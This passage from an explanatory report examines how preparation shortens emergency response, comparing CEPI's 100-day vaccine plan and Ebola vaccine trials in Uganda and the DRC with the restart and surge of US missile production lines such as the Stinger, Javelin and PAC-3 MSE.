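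The schedule shortens the *critical path*, the longest chain of dependent steps, which sets the shortest possible total time. Speeding up a step outside that chain does not bring the end date forward. Animal toxicity studies, for example, lie on the critical path if human trials can't begin without them. With enough earlier evidence on the platform, developers can run both at once. CEPI compares this to a Formula 1 pit stop, which once took more than a minute and now takes less than two seconds because teams prepare thoroughly and do many jobs at the same time.

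Moderna needed 65 days to reach human trials and another 277 to reach authorisation, while CEPI's plan allows 35 and 63. Of the 244 days saved, only 30 would come from faster design and manufacture, and the other 214 would come from testing and approval. A prototype is therefore more useful as a source of evidence than as a head start on design. If regulators don't accept what developers have learned from it, most of the expected saving disappears.

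CEPI lists five prerequisites for the plan:

1. Developers have well-studied prototype vaccines against representative viruses from multiple families.
2. Trial sites and laboratories around the world are ready to start, with shared standards and tools.
3. Researchers can measure early whether a vaccine has produced a protective immune response.
4. Manufacturers can quickly make and check the first batches that are suitable for people.
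5. Surveillance systems can identify the pathogen, and the people most at risk, early in the outbreak.

### What preparation can't shorten

The human immune response limits how quickly a vaccine can be tested. Researchers usually wait 14 to 21 days after vaccination to see a full response. If a vaccine needs one dose, the eight-week testing stage still leaves 35 to 42 days to recruit volunteers, vaccinate them and analyse their blood. If it needs two doses 28 days apart, the wait takes 42 to 49 of the 56 days, which leaves one or two weeks for the other work.

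CEPI's eight weeks therefore apply to a single-dose vaccine under favourable conditions. The Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines both used two doses. The developer of a two-dose vaccine might predict the final response from blood taken after the first dose, but CEPI acknowledges that early measurements may be less informative for vaccines that need several doses. Single-dose vaccines also have a drawback, since the protection from some of them falls sharply over time.

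A strong immune response may also fail to protect people. Researchers need a *correlate of protection*, a measurement such as an antibody level that predicts whether a vaccinated person will avoid the disease. They can't confirm one for a new virus until enough people have been exposed to it. A correlate from a related virus would help, but might not apply to the new one. CEPI would therefore rely on early immune markers only in grave situations, such as an outbreak of a virus that spreads fast and kills many of the people it infects. For a milder disease, the danger of authorising a vaccine that doesn't work could outweigh the benefit of having it sooner.

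The schedule for the first stage is tight too. CEPI estimates that making clinical batches would take five to seven weeks, even with previous experience of the platform. If it took seven, the plan would be two weeks late before anyone received a dose. Moderna took six weeks to produce its first batch, so the plan requires manufacturers to match or beat one of the best performances of 2020.

A virus without a usable prototype falls outside the 100-day plan. CEPI estimates that future vaccines will take from 100 days to more than 300, depending on the virus, the evidence available and the severity of the outbreak. The 100-day figure describes the best-prepared case, and a planner who treats it as an average would order far too little bridging stock or prepare too little of whatever replaces that stock.

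The estimates come mostly from interviews. CEPI and McKinsey spoke to 46 people, half of them from vaccine developers, and went back to interviewees to check the proposed timelines. They did not observe the development processes directly. CEPI also cautions that the savings depend on many organisations coordinating closely, which is unlikely without extensive preparation.

### The vaccine libraries in 2026

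In January 2026, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat concluded that the 100-day target was "not yet achievable in many areas". Vaccines were further ahead than diagnostic tests and treatments, but a global vaccine library remained largely a concept. Funders and developers still had to agree on who would run it, who could use its data and who would own the designs. For now, there is a scattered collection of vaccine candidates at different stages.

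CEPI's portfolio includes work on 13 virus families, somewhat under half of the total if there are about 30. It also includes early work on vaccines that might protect against many coronaviruses. The Secretariat reports that new candidates against Nipah and Rift Valley fever entered their first human trials in 2025, while candidates against MERS and Lassa fever moved to mid-stage trials. The scorecard in the same report lists only three vaccine candidates that moved up a stage, with one each for Ebola and Rift Valley fever entering Phase II and one for mpox entering Phase III. The lists do not match, so any exact count of recent progress is doubtful.

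Both accounts are consistent with a shortage of vaccines in late development. A vaccine against a virus that is not circulating has few customers, and there are few cases for an efficacy trial. The Secretariat found that late-stage work on such vaccines lacks funding. Cuts to US mRNA research have made this worse, since American developers account for 72 per cent of the mRNA candidates in human trials.

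A prototype vaccine can be valuable before it has completed every trial. When Marburg virus broke out in Rwanda in 2024, health workers began receiving an experimental vaccine within ten days after the outbreak was declared. The Sabin Vaccine Institute had already tested the vaccine in people and had doses in store. The outbreak was too small and short to establish whether the vaccine protected anyone, but the episode suggests that an early-stage candidate can save a lot of time when it targets the right virus and a small stockpile already exists.

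Researchers are also trying to make prototypes that need no adaptation. Gavi's *World's first AI‑designed vaccine explained* (June 2026) describes how University of Cambridge researchers gave an AI system the genetic codes of many coronaviruses, and it designed a single antigen meant to protect against the whole family. If this worked, the library could hold a finished vaccine for future coronaviruses instead of a template. The evidence is thin so far. The first trial tested safety in 39 people and found a "modest" effect on the immune system, according to MyJoyOnline's *'World-first' vaccine designed by artificial intelligence*. A second study of about 200 people should measure the immune response better.

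An Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo has since been a harder test of the prototype idea. The cause is Bundibugyo ebolavirus, a relative of the Zaire species, against which a licensed vaccine has existed for years. CEPI wants prototypes for roughly this situation, in which a dangerous virus has a well-studied relative. By 13 September 2026 the epidemic had caused more than 7,200 confirmed cases and over 3,500 deaths, and no licensed Bundibugyo vaccine existed, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling for Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

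The outbreak was already under way around June, when news of the Cambridge vaccine appeared. On 26 October, more than 100 days later, CEPI was still citing the disease as an example of one without an approved vaccine, in a statement carried by allAfrica's *Strengthening Africa's Outbreak-Ready Evidence Generation Capabilities* (2026). The delay shows that a licensed vaccine against one species does not guarantee a quick vaccine against another. It does not refute CEPI's plan, because the goal applies to pandemic threats and the five prerequisites were not in place.

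Manufacturers had neglected Bundibugyo, one of the rarer Ebola species, because outbreaks of these species are unpredictable and there was little assurance that anyone would buy a vaccine, according to The Standard's *Race Against Ebola*. CEPI and Gavi, which finances vaccines for poorer countries, responded with a plan to have a vaccine ready for trials within months.

By late August CEPI was supporting five Bundibugyo candidates on different platforms, according to CEPI's *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026). The fifth, from the Egyptian company Minapharm, uses a weakened poxvirus as its carrier. A similar technology underlies a licensed smallpox and mpox vaccine, and an earlier vaccine built this way had produced lasting immunity against Zaire, a close relative of Bundibugyo. Before its first human trial, Minapharm still had to complete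 preclinical work that a vaccine library would have finished before the epidemic began.

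## Settling trials, approvals and contracts before the emergency

A vaccine can spend months waiting between trials for a committee to meet, a contract to go through or a regulator to reply. Developers call these gaps *white space*. CEPI estimated in its 2022 study that ordinary vaccine development contains about 12 months of white space, and that COVID-19 developers cut it to less than three weeks. Like the study's other estimates, this one rests largely on interviews, but even half of that saving would be about four times the 42 days Moderna needed to produce its first batch.

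Many vaccines fail, so developers normally finish one stage before paying for the next, and they put off building factories for the same reason. Removing the wait means somebody has to accept the loss if the vaccine doesn't work.

### How developers cut the waiting in 2020

Companies also saved time by removing layers of management and letting expert teams decide whether to continue before all the data were in. At Moderna, the chief executive met the working teams every day.

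Developers also merged trial phases. Traditionally, Phase I checks safety in a small group and Phase II looks for signs that the vaccine works, before the Phase III efficacy trial begins. Each phase needs its own plan, approvals and volunteers. Moderna ran Phase I and Phase II as separate trials and took 19 weeks to get from its first volunteer to Phase III. Pfizer-BioNTech tested several candidates at once, moved the best into a combined Phase II/III trial and took 13 weeks. It had started human trials 38 days after Moderna, yet both companies began efficacy trials on the same day. The drawback is that merging removes the pause when developers would normally review the results and perhaps stop.

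Regulators saved time through *rolling review*, in which they read data as it comes in instead of waiting for a complete application. Pfizer used software to clean its trial data and had a final data set 22 hours after the last entries, instead of the usual three to six weeks. But rolling review takes up a lot of regulators' time, and CEPI doubts that many agencies have the staff to do it for several developers at once.

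The most expensive method was to overlap steps at financial risk. AstraZeneca signed manufacturing agreements in April 2020 and began commercial-scale production that summer, while its Phase II trials were still running. If the vaccine had failed, those doses would have been worthless. Governments and other funders made the risk acceptable by paying for much of the production in advance.

All these methods depend on money and attention that usually arrive only after an emergency begins. A trial plan, ethics approval or contract can be ready years earlier, and two outbreaks in Uganda show how much difference that makes.

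### Uganda in 2022 and 2025

Sudan virus, a relative of the Zaire ebolavirus, has no licensed vaccine. Uganda declared an outbreak on 20 September 2022, according to the World Health Organization's *Public health round-up* (2022), and WHO and the Ugandan government soon decided to test three experimental vaccines. STAT's *An early lesson from the Uganda Ebola vaccine trial* (2022) reports that preparing the trial took roughly 80 days. A similar effort in West Africa eight years earlier had taken more than five months. By the time the Ugandan trial was ready, the country had gone more than two weeks without a new case, and the outbreak ended before the investigators could enrol anyone.

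At the start, there were not enough filled vials of any of the three vaccines. Two existed as frozen bulk liquid, and WHO's Ana Maria Henao-Restrepo told STAT that filling vials from bulk takes 60 to 90 days. Oxford University had to order the third from the Serum Institute of India, which made 90,000 doses in 60 days. The frozen bulk therefore gave little or no head start over a vaccine made to order.

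Uganda declared its next Sudan virus outbreak on 30 January 2025, and the first volunteer received a vaccine four days later. Muttamba, Bosa and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing an intra outbreak ring vaccination clinical trial for Sudan Ebola virus*, describe what the investigators did each day:

- **Day 0:** they called up staff who had trained for the 2022 trial.
- **Day 1:** the staff took a refresher course, and the ethics and regulatory bodies cleared the trial.
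- **Day 2:** teams set up cold storage, rehearsed the procedures and began moving into the field.
- **Day 3:** the vaccine arrived from the national medical stores.
- **Day 4:** the first participant enrolled.

Almost everything used in the outbreak vaccine trial was left over from 2022. The vaccine came from IAVI, a nonprofit developer that had about 2,000 vials in Uganda, according to Gupta (2025), in *What it takes to launch a world-first vaccination trial during an outbreak*. The investigators had kept the 2022 protocol up to date and stayed in touch with the trial's sponsors and regulators. They checked with the manufacturer that the vials had stayed cold for the two years. Makerere University Lung Institute, which ran the trial, had permission to spend its own money until the sponsors' funds arrived. Up to 100 trained people were ready to start.

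### What the paperwork contributed and what the doses contributed

A trial can start only when the last thing it needs is ready:

$$T_{\text{start}} = \max(T_{\text{doses}},\ T_{\text{approvals}},\ T_{\text{staff}},\ T_{\text{money}})$$

In 2022 the doses took 60 to 90 days. The approvals took at most about 80 days, but they may have needed much less time, since there was no benefit to finishing them before the doses arrived. In 2025 all four were ready within four days.

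If Uganda had had the approved protocol in 2025 but only frozen bulk vaccine, the trial would have started 60 to 90 days after the declaration, and the whole outbreak lasted 86 days. If it had had the vials but no protocol, investigators, ethics boards and two sets of sponsors would have had to agree on a plan from scratch, which might have taken three weeks or ten. Nine people had confirmed infections by 12 February, and the final total was 14, so even with a three-week delay the trial would have lost most of its chance to test the vaccine.

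Either the paperwork or the vials alone would have achieved very little, so it makes little sense to divide the days saved between them. The 2022 record gives firmer evidence for the vials, though, because the 60-to-90-day figure comes from someone who had just managed the work, whereas nobody has measured the effect of the approvals separately.

Although the trial had been approved in advance, the ethics and regulatory bodies still had to clear it again in 2025. They already knew the document, and they cleared the trial in a day. They also approved an amendment that added a study of participants' immune responses.

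These preparations were modest, but someone had to pay for them with no guarantee that they would be used. Mike Ryan, who led WHO's emergencies programme in 2022, admitted that a funder could prepare the doses and the trial sites "and never use them". Seth Berkley, then head of Gavi, pointed out that the United States already accepts that risk for smallpox, storing the vaccine, destroying it when it expires and buying more.

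### Why the fast trial gave no clear answer

The 2025 trial used *ring vaccination*. For each new case, the team listed everyone who had been in contact with the patient in the previous 21 days, and these contacts formed a ring. A random draw decided whether each ring received the vaccine at once or 21 days later, as Global Health Now's *Launching a Vaccine Trial During an Ebola Outbreak* explains. If the vaccine works, fewer people should fall ill in the rings vaccinated at once.

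The team vaccinated just over 130 people in 17 rings, but no estimate of how well the vaccine protected them seems to have appeared. Gupta, of IAVI, was still waiting for results in August 2025. *Five Hot Topics in Tropical Medicine*, a later review, describes the full trial data as unpublished, and Muttamba and colleagues report only on the launch.

The trial probably never had much chance of a clear result, because only about five more cases came to light after 12 February. Even if all five had been in rings waiting for the vaccine, an ineffective vaccine would produce that result by chance once in 32 times, assuming the two groups were the same size. The real evidence would be weaker, because people in the same ring infect each other and some patients may not have belonged to any ring. Launching quickly was still worthwhile, since a larger outbreak would have given the trial many more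 cases.

### The Bundibugyo epidemic of 2026

These arrangements were needed again on 15 May 2026, when the authorities declared an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2022 Berkley had named Bundibugyo, the species responsible, as another for which the world should already have had vials and approved trial protocols, but the world still had neither when the outbreak was declared.

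CEPI committed money quickly, signing its first vaccine contracts within two weeks, according to *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026). Fast contracts don't always bring fast deliveries, as the US Army found with its Stinger missiles, but in this case the supplier kept up. The Serum Institute reported in July that it had made about 620,000 doses of an Oxford vaccine within two weeks (Business Day, *Oxford launches first human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine*, 2026).

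Planning the trials was slower. In early June, WHO officials were still discussing how to run them, according to WXXI News' *What will it take to get a vaccine for the Ebola strain* (2026). The Trump administration's cuts had eliminated a US government research division that had helped design and run the West African trials. Elizabeth Higgs, a former official there, said that two years earlier the division would already have mounted a response.

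The efficacy trial, Tumaini, began on 23 October with Ervebo, the licensed vaccine against Zaire ebolavirus, which may or may not protect against Bundibugyo. The first volunteers received the Oxford vaccine on 30 November, according to allAfrica's *First Vaccine Designed for Bundibugyo Ebolavirus Begins Efficacy Testing in DRC* (2026).

| Outbreak and vaccine | Doses at the declaration | Trial plan at the declaration | Days until the first vaccination in an efficacy trial |
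|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda 2022, three Sudan virus vaccines | In frozen bulk, or not yet made | None | Outbreak ended first |
| Uganda 2025, IAVI's vaccine | About 2,000 in vials, in the country | Approved in 2022 | 4 |
| DRC 2026, Ervebo | Licensed for a related virus | None ready | 161 |
| DRC 2026, Oxford's vaccine | Not yet made | None ready | 199 |

The Oxford doses existed for at least 140 days before anyone received one in the efficacy trial. In that time, confirmed cases in the country rose from about 1,900 to more than 12,100. Nobody knows yet whether the vaccine works, so those cases cannot be counted as preventable.

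Not all of the 140 days were idle. WHO's advisers had asked for more animal data in May, and the vaccine first had to go through a small safety trial, which gave its first dose in late July. Getting from that dose to the efficacy trial took about four months, while CEPI's 100-day plan allows eight weeks for all human testing. Part of the last stretch was plainly spent waiting. WHO's advisers reviewed the vaccine in the week Tumaini began, but volunteers received it more than five weeks after the review, once the advisers had recommended it and the Congolese regulator had approved it.

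Missing science does less to explain Ervebo's 161 days, since the vaccine already had a licence and a long safety record. But the comparison with Uganda is unfair for other reasons. More than 100 armed groups operate in the affected region, and fighting has displaced nearly a million people in Ituri province alone, according to *Epidemic Coalition Focuses on Bundibugyo Ebola Vaccine* (Chironda, 2026). A finished protocol would not have made the roads safe, but with one the trial could have been under way in June, when there were far fewer contacts to trace.

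The Tumaini trial should at least be easier to extend, because several vaccines can join it under one protocol. Moderna's vaccine was due to follow Oxford's. WHO expects results in early 2027, according to allAfrica's *Two New Candidate Vaccines to Join Ebola Trial As Treatment Research Advances*.

### Approving platforms and immune markers in advance

The Oxford vaccine uses the same carrier virus as the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine, so much of what a regulator might ask about it was already known before the epidemic. CEPI wants developers to compile a *master file* of safety data on everything that stays the same from one vaccine to the next. A regulator would review and approve the file between emergencies, so in an outbreak the developer would submit only the data on the new part.

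CEPI would combine this with trial designs that regulators have already accepted and with emergency rules for several kinds of outbreak. It estimates that better regulatory preparation could save about a month. The closest precedent is the updated COVID-19 vaccines against the Omicron variant, which reached Phase II trials very quickly because regulators already knew the platform. However, a master file does not cover side effects caused by the new antigen, and one country's regulator may not accept another's approval.

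The bigger saving would come from accepting an immune marker in place of observed protection. One way to do this is *immunobridging*. Researchers vaccinate animals, expose them to the virus and find the antibody level at which they survive. They then vaccinate people and check whether their antibodies reach that level. If so, the regulator infers that the vaccine protects people too.

Sudan virus looks like a good candidate for this method, because outbreaks are rare and often too small for an efficacy trial. In animal studies, IAVI's vaccine protected every vaccinated animal, and one dose gave people an immune response that lasted at least six months (IAVI's *Sudan virus vaccine development program*). The immune study that Uganda's regulators allowed in 2025 could add to this evidence even if the trial never shows protection. The weak point is that an antibody level that protects an animal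 may not protect a person.

Regulators have done some of this. The US Food and Drug Administration gave fast-track status to a vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, based on an immune measurement agreed in advance. Russia and India, like China, authorised COVID-19 vaccines early using immune data. CEPI sees no evident harm from those decisions, but regulators with stricter standards did not do the same.

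### The safety objection

The main argument against early authorisation is that a vaccine goes into healthy people, many of whom would never have caught the disease. A short trial can miss a rare side effect. If a vaccine seriously harms one person in 10,000, a trial that vaccinates 1,000 people has about a one in ten chance of including even one case. Some vaccines can also make a later infection worse, and a good antibody response does not rule that out. If an early vaccine fails or does harm, people may refuse the next one.

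How much a rare fatal side effect matters depends on who receives the vaccine. In past Sudan virus outbreaks, about 12 per cent of patients' contacts became infected, and at least 41 per cent of patients died, so a contact's chance of dying was about 5 per cent. A vaccine that prevented only a tenth of those deaths would save about 5,000 lives per million contacts vaccinated, far more than the 100 lost to a side effect that killed one in 10,000. Among people whose chance of infection is one in 100,000, the same side effect would still kill 100 per million, but even a perfect vaccine would save only about four.

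CEPI accepts most of the objection, so it would limit the first authorisation to the people at highest risk. It also says nobody should use the fast route until research has removed the most serious safety risks and regulators have changed their rules.

WHO's advisers were more cautious still in 2026. They recommended that doctors use the Bundibugyo vaccines only in clinical trials, even though the disease was killing a large share of its patients (Africa Global Village's *Experts convened by WHO advise on candidate treatments and vaccines*). A ring trial offers the vaccine to the contacts who have most to gain while collecting evidence, but it reaches few people at first. By mid-November the Tumaini trial had enrolled a little over 140 participants, while the DRC was recording 400 to 500 new infections a week, according to Yeni Şafak's *Two Ebola vaccine candidates to begin phase 2 trials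 in DRC*.

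## Keeping production running: why some US missiles surged and others did not

The investigators in Uganda started within four days because their vials and their approved plan were both ready. In May 2022 the US Army had the equivalent of the plan but not of the vials. Congress had voted money to replace the Stinger missiles that the United States was sending to Ukraine, and that month the Army signed a $624 million contract with the manufacturer, Raytheon. The Army and Raytheon at first thought production could resume in 2023, but they later put the first deliveries at mid-2026 or after. Production of some other missiles, bought under the same emergency rules, rose sharply within two years.

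### How fast a line can run

The minimum sustaining rate is the lowest output that keeps a production line open. The *single-shift rate* is what the existing plant can make with one eight-hour shift, five days a week. The *maximum rate* is the most that plant can make, usually by adding shifts. The difference between a line's current output and its maximum rate is how much it can surge without new equipment.

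Suppose the invented line from the bridging-stock example has a minimum sustaining rate of 20 units a month, a single-shift rate of 50 and a maximum of 100. A customer who orders 20 a month keeps the line open, but the factory has work for less than half of one shift. To reach 50, it has to hire and train people. To reach 100, it has to add shifts and find five times as many parts as it needs at 20. Going beyond 100 takes new machines or a new building.

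A factory's maximum production rate can also fall without any change to the building. The Army's figure for maximum production of the Javelin anti-tank missile dropped after Russia invaded Ukraine, just when the United States wanted more missiles. The rocket motor supplier had fallen behind, and the factory was short of workers and test equipment.

### What a line loses when it stops

The U.S. Army says it received its last new Stingers in 2005. By 2022, it was planning a replacement instead of buying more.

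Foreign orders kept Stinger production from ending completely, though Raytheon started and stopped the line at least seven times to fill them. According to L3Harris (2024), a supplier it now owns also kept making rocket motors for these customers and for the Army's repair programme. Raytheon was still working on a foreign order when Russia invaded Ukraine, as its missile chief acknowledged in GovConWire's *Raytheon Secures $624M Contract to Restock Army Stinger Missiles; Wes Kremer Quoted* (2022).

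This was less of a warm line than it might appear on paper. Foreign customers supplied many of the rare old parts themselves, as Loidolt notes, so their orders did little to keep Raytheon's own suppliers in business. Production that stops between orders also gives workers a reason to leave.

Some of the worst trouble was that nobody still made several components of the seeker, the part of the missile that finds the target. One of these components belonged to a detector that senses infrared and ultraviolet light, so engineers had to redesign the detector. The new one then had to pass tests showing that it did everything the old one did, according to the defence publisher Janes. The Army planned to use up its remaining old detectors in the meantime and expected missiles with the new one from 2026. Engineers could have done this work at any time in the previous 18 years, but nobody had ordered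 enough missiles to justify it.

Workers assemble the Stinger by hand, and most of those who knew how had also retired. Raytheon brought some of them back to teach their successors. Its engineers worked from old drawings and took test equipment out of storage, according to Military Watch Magazine, as cited by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN in *США заново вчаться виробляти ПЗРК Stinger, який раптом знову став потрібен*.

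The repair programme could not make up for these losses. Technicians at an Army ammunition plant fixed faulty guidance sections using new components or parts from missiles beyond repair. This kept the stockpile usable and preserved some testing skills, but it didn't train anyone to build a missile from scratch.

### Whether the new Stingers have arrived

The contract called for 1,300 missiles by the end of June 2026, Inside Defense reported when the Army signed it. Military Watch Magazine reported that deliveries began in 2026, according to UNIAN, whose summary gives no number. *U.S. Army Prepares To Field New Stingers, Progressing On M-SHORAD*, an undated article by Everstine, says the Army will field the first missiles "in the near future". The first missiles have probably arrived, but there seems to be no official confirmation of that or of the number delivered.

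By then the Army was already planning the Stinger's successor. It has asked companies how they would supply 11,000 missiles over ten years, starting with 200 in fiscal 2028 and 500 in fiscal 2029, according to Military Times' *The US Army wants thousands of air defense missiles* (2026). The United States gave Ukraine more than 3,000 Stingers, so the successor would take several years to replace even that many. If the Army stopped buying Stingers as soon as the new missile appeared, it would again depend on a production line that could not yet meet emergency demand.

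Foreign demand may prevent that. In *Sustaining the Stinger* (2026), Forecast International expects export orders to keep the line busy well after the successor enters service, partly because clearing a new American missile for export takes a long time. In April 2025 the State Department approved a possible sale of up to 600 Stingers to Morocco. RTX (2026), Raytheon's parent company, announced that Raytheon plans to double production, with guidance sections from Germany and final assembly in the Netherlands. These orders could help the line more than the earlier ones did if they arrive steadily and pay for new parts.

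### Loidolt's comparison of four missiles

The Stinger is one of four missiles that Loidolt compared to find out why production rose for some and not for others. He chose guided weapons that the United States gave Ukraine before 2024 and that officials or manufacturers wanted to produce faster. The Army manages all four, so differences between the armed services can't explain the results.

Much of the published evidence on rising output came from a September 2024 Pentagon press release. Loidolt points out that the Pentagon had no reason to include weapons whose output stagnated. Adding the Stinger helps correct that bias, since studying only successes could not show what separates them from failures.

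| Missile | In service since | Buying before the invasion | Change in production rate, 2022–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stinger (anti-aircraft) | 1981 | No US purchase for 18 years | No new US missiles yet |
| Javelin (anti-tank) | 1996 | US and foreign orders together needed to reach the minimum sustaining rate | Up 14% |
| GMLRS (guided artillery rocket) | 2005 | Over 26,000 in 2017–21, including foreign orders | Up 40% |
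| PAC-3 MSE (Patriot interceptor) | 2015 | Over 1,000 for the US Army in 2015–21 | Up over 100% |

The Javelin line was barely running when the war in Ukraine began. Early in the war, the United States gave Ukraine about a third of its Javelins, which would have taken about five years to replace at the existing production rate. The Army ordered more than 2,000 in May 2022 alone, and the manufacturer set out to double production, but output rose by only 14 per cent in two years. A line running at its minimum sustaining rate keeps its basic skills and suppliers but may have very little room to grow.

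The GMLRS line did better, almost certainly reaching an output of 14,000 rockets a year in 2024. Loidolt's article gives the figure as 14,000 a month, but that would be 168,000 a year, more than six times what all the customers he counts bought between 2017 and 2021. An annual rate of 14,000 also fits a 40 per cent rise from 10,000.

Even 10,000 a year is nearly double the average annual purchase of about 5,200 in those five years. Orders may have been growing towards the end of the period, or the rate may be what the factory could make. In the second case, the 40 per cent rise is a gain in capacity, and the army may not have received 40 per cent more rockets.

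Steady orders gave the GMLRS managers reason to deal with problems early. They made a lifetime buy of the special chips in its guidance system, and by 2021 the manufacturer was building up a second supplier of rocket motors. The Army had also listed the components that were going out of date, including parts of the fuze and the guidance set. But in late 2023 it still had to restart production of the containers that hold the rockets and update the guidance set again.

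Production of the PAC-3 MSE rose the most, although it is the most advanced of the four missiles. Its managers considered how soon each part might go out of production when choosing parts, and they scheduled redesigns of the missile before parts became unavailable. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, began expanding its factory in 2019 and finished in late 2022. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, the company already planned to make 500 interceptors a year, and it later reached 550 a year ahead of schedule.

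Loidolt concludes that the Army's prewar purchases and investments mattered more than the emergency money and legal powers that followed. All four missiles got quick contracts and extra funding, so those measures don't explain why the results differed so much.

### How far the evidence goes

Four missiles are too few to establish on their own that earlier buying made a difference. If it had made none, there would still be a one-in-six chance that the two missiles with steady orders had the two largest rises in production.

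The age of the designs might explain the difference instead. The table lists the missiles from oldest to newest, and output rose more for each one than for the one before it. Newer missiles have fewer parts that nobody makes any more, and armies buy more of them because they want the latest model, so age could produce both the steady orders and the faster growth. Artillery shells are evidence against this, since their output also rose sharply and their design dates from the Second World War, but they have no seekers or guidance chips to go out of date.

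The manufacturer is a less likely explanation. Lockheed Martin makes GMLRS and PAC-3 MSE, the two successes, but it also makes Javelins.

The PAC-3 MSE result has another weakness. If output doubled from about 250 a year to the 500 that Lockheed had already planned, almost all of the rise would have happened without the war. The result is good evidence that a factory expansion begun in 2019 raised output by 2024, but much weaker evidence that a warm line can surge in an emergency.

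GMLRS is a better test because its expansion plan was less advanced. But its managers had also invested in suppliers and parts, and the Javelin shows that orders without enough investment can leave a production line unable to increase output. Loidolt himself accepts that buying missiles may not be enough. A government that wants response capacity should probably make its peacetime orders large enough to pay for a second supplier and redesigning old parts.

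It is also hard to check whether the emergency money was equal. Loidolt (2026) says in *The Pentagon Needs a Playbook for Munitions Surge Production* that the missiles that stagnated received support similar to the others, but the published sums can't be compared directly. The Pentagon reported $755 million for investments related to PAC-3 MSE and $78 million for improving Javelin production. The first figure may include missile purchases, while the second doesn't.

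The two-year window also favours Loidolt's conclusion, because major US missiles take 25 to 51 months to manufacture, according to CSIS's *Is the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing?*. A missile ordered in May 2022 would have arrived between about June 2024 and August 2026, mostly after the period he measured. He acknowledges in the 2026 article that the full results of the emergency investments are "still yet to come".

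By July 2025 Lockheed Martin could make 2,400 Javelins a year, and it expected to reach 3,960 by late 2026, according to Lockheed Martin's *Innovating for Excellence* (2025). If the 14 per cent rise brought the line to 2,400, it started at about 2,100, and 3,960 would be nearly double that. The manufacturer would then be close to the goal it set in May 2022, four and a half years after setting it.

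The Stinger's wait of about four years was within the normal range for major missiles, so part of it would have occurred even if the line had been kept running. But the Army and Raytheon had expected to restart production in 2023, and the missing parts and workers help explain why that didn't happen.

Loidolt's conclusion is therefore most convincing as a claim about speed. Emergency money can raise missile output, but most of the effect comes after two years. A planner who needs more missiles sooner has to rely on stock and existing factory capacity.

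### What a restart costs

The cost of restarting the Stinger line is hard to separate from the cost of the missiles. The $624 million contract for 1,300 missiles works out to $480,000 each, but it also covered test equipment, engineering support and the replacement of outdated components. Raytheon would have needed some of that even if the line had never slowed down.

The recent restart of a plant that makes aircraft decoys shows more clearly what a buyer may have to pay for. According to the U.S. Army's *Army awards major multi-service aviation countermeasures contract to Chemring*, a Pentagon programme that supports the defence industry is paying to buy intellectual property, restart the plant and provide technical support for production. The government also promised to buy up to $105 million of the plant's output over three years. That promise is separate from the cost of the restart,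 but without it the company might not reopen the plant, because it would have no assurance of continued sales.

The delay in restarting a cold line can cost more than the restart itself. In the invented example, an emergency uses 100 units a month, and a line that makes 20 a month needs a bridging stock of 1,440. If the line were cold and delivered nothing for four years, roughly the wait for the Stinger, an emergency of that length would need a stock of 4,800 units. If holding a unit costs 10 per cent of its price each year, holding the additional 3,360 units would cost as much each year as buying 336.

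Keeping the line at 20 a month costs the price of 240 units a year if the army throws them all away. That is still cheaper than holding the additional stock. The army could lower the cost by using some of the units in training or selling them to allies.

By comparison, if restarting the line costs as much as 500 units and the chance of an emergency is 5 per cent a year, the expected cost of the restart is the price of 25 units a year.

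Whether it is worth keeping the line open depends on how long the emergency lasts. In a six-month emergency, the planner needs a stock of 600 units with a cold line and 480 with a slow one, so keeping the line open saves only the price of 12 units a year. If the extra units have no use, the line pays for itself only when the planner is preparing for an emergency longer than about 38 months. A government that would accept running out of missiles saves nothing by avoiding a larger stockpile, so it would need another way to value the earlier deliveries.

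Loidolt recommends that the Pentagon treat continued production of selected munitions as part of military readiness and fund it every year. This would stop the armed services from cutting missile orders whenever they need money for something else. The calculation suggests starting with weapons that a long war would use up quickly and whose production takes years to restart.

### The 2026 agreements

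In January 2026 the Pentagon began signing *framework agreements*, in which it states how much it intends to buy over as many as seven years so that companies will invest in new plant. Lockheed Martin's agreements would raise PAC-3 MSE capacity from about 600 interceptors a year to 2,000 by 2030. They would also raise capacity for THAAD interceptors, which destroy ballistic missiles at high altitude, from 96 a year to 400. RTX agreed to increase production of several other missiles, including the Tomahawk cruise missile, which would rise to more than 1,000 a year. These totals include missiles for foreign customers.

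In April the Army awarded Lockheed Martin $4.7 billion to speed up PAC-3 MSE production (Ames, 2026, *U.S. Army advances accelerated PAC-3 MSE production through contract action*). By late July the potential total had reached $58.6 billion (CSIS, *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*). A THAAD contract worth up to $35 billion came in June, and in October Raytheon won a $6.3 billion contract to replace interceptors used in combat (Fletcher, 2026, *Pentagon, Raytheon sign $6.3B deal to replenish US missile interceptor supply*). The large PAC-3 MSE and THAAD contracts let work begin before the two sides agree on all the terms, as the Stinger order did in 2022.

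To make 2,000 PAC-3 MSE interceptors a year by 2030, Lockheed Martin has to raise output by about 35 per cent annually. Output grew faster than that between 2022 and 2024, but the company had begun expanding the factory three years earlier. It has now committed more than $9 billion to new capacity and started building another centre in Camden, Arkansas. If this centre also takes about three years, it will open around 2029, leaving little time to correct mistakes before the 2030 target.

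The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes 3,203 PAC-3 MSE interceptors, more than five years' production at the current rate, and 857 THAAD interceptors, almost nine years' production. The war with Iran has drained US stocks of both. Manufacturing lead times are 25 to 51 months, so an interceptor ordered in July 2026 might not arrive until between August 2028 and October 2030.

The Pentagon is also ordering cheaper missiles that companies can make in large numbers. It signed an agreement with the defence company Anduril in May 2026 and expects the first 1,000 of Anduril's ground-launched cruise missiles in 2027. A Tomahawk, by comparison, takes 34 months from contract to first delivery. If the cheaper missiles arrive on time, they could act as a bridging stock while production of advanced missiles catches up. But the designs are new, and CSIS cautions that the Pentagon still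 has to test which of them work.

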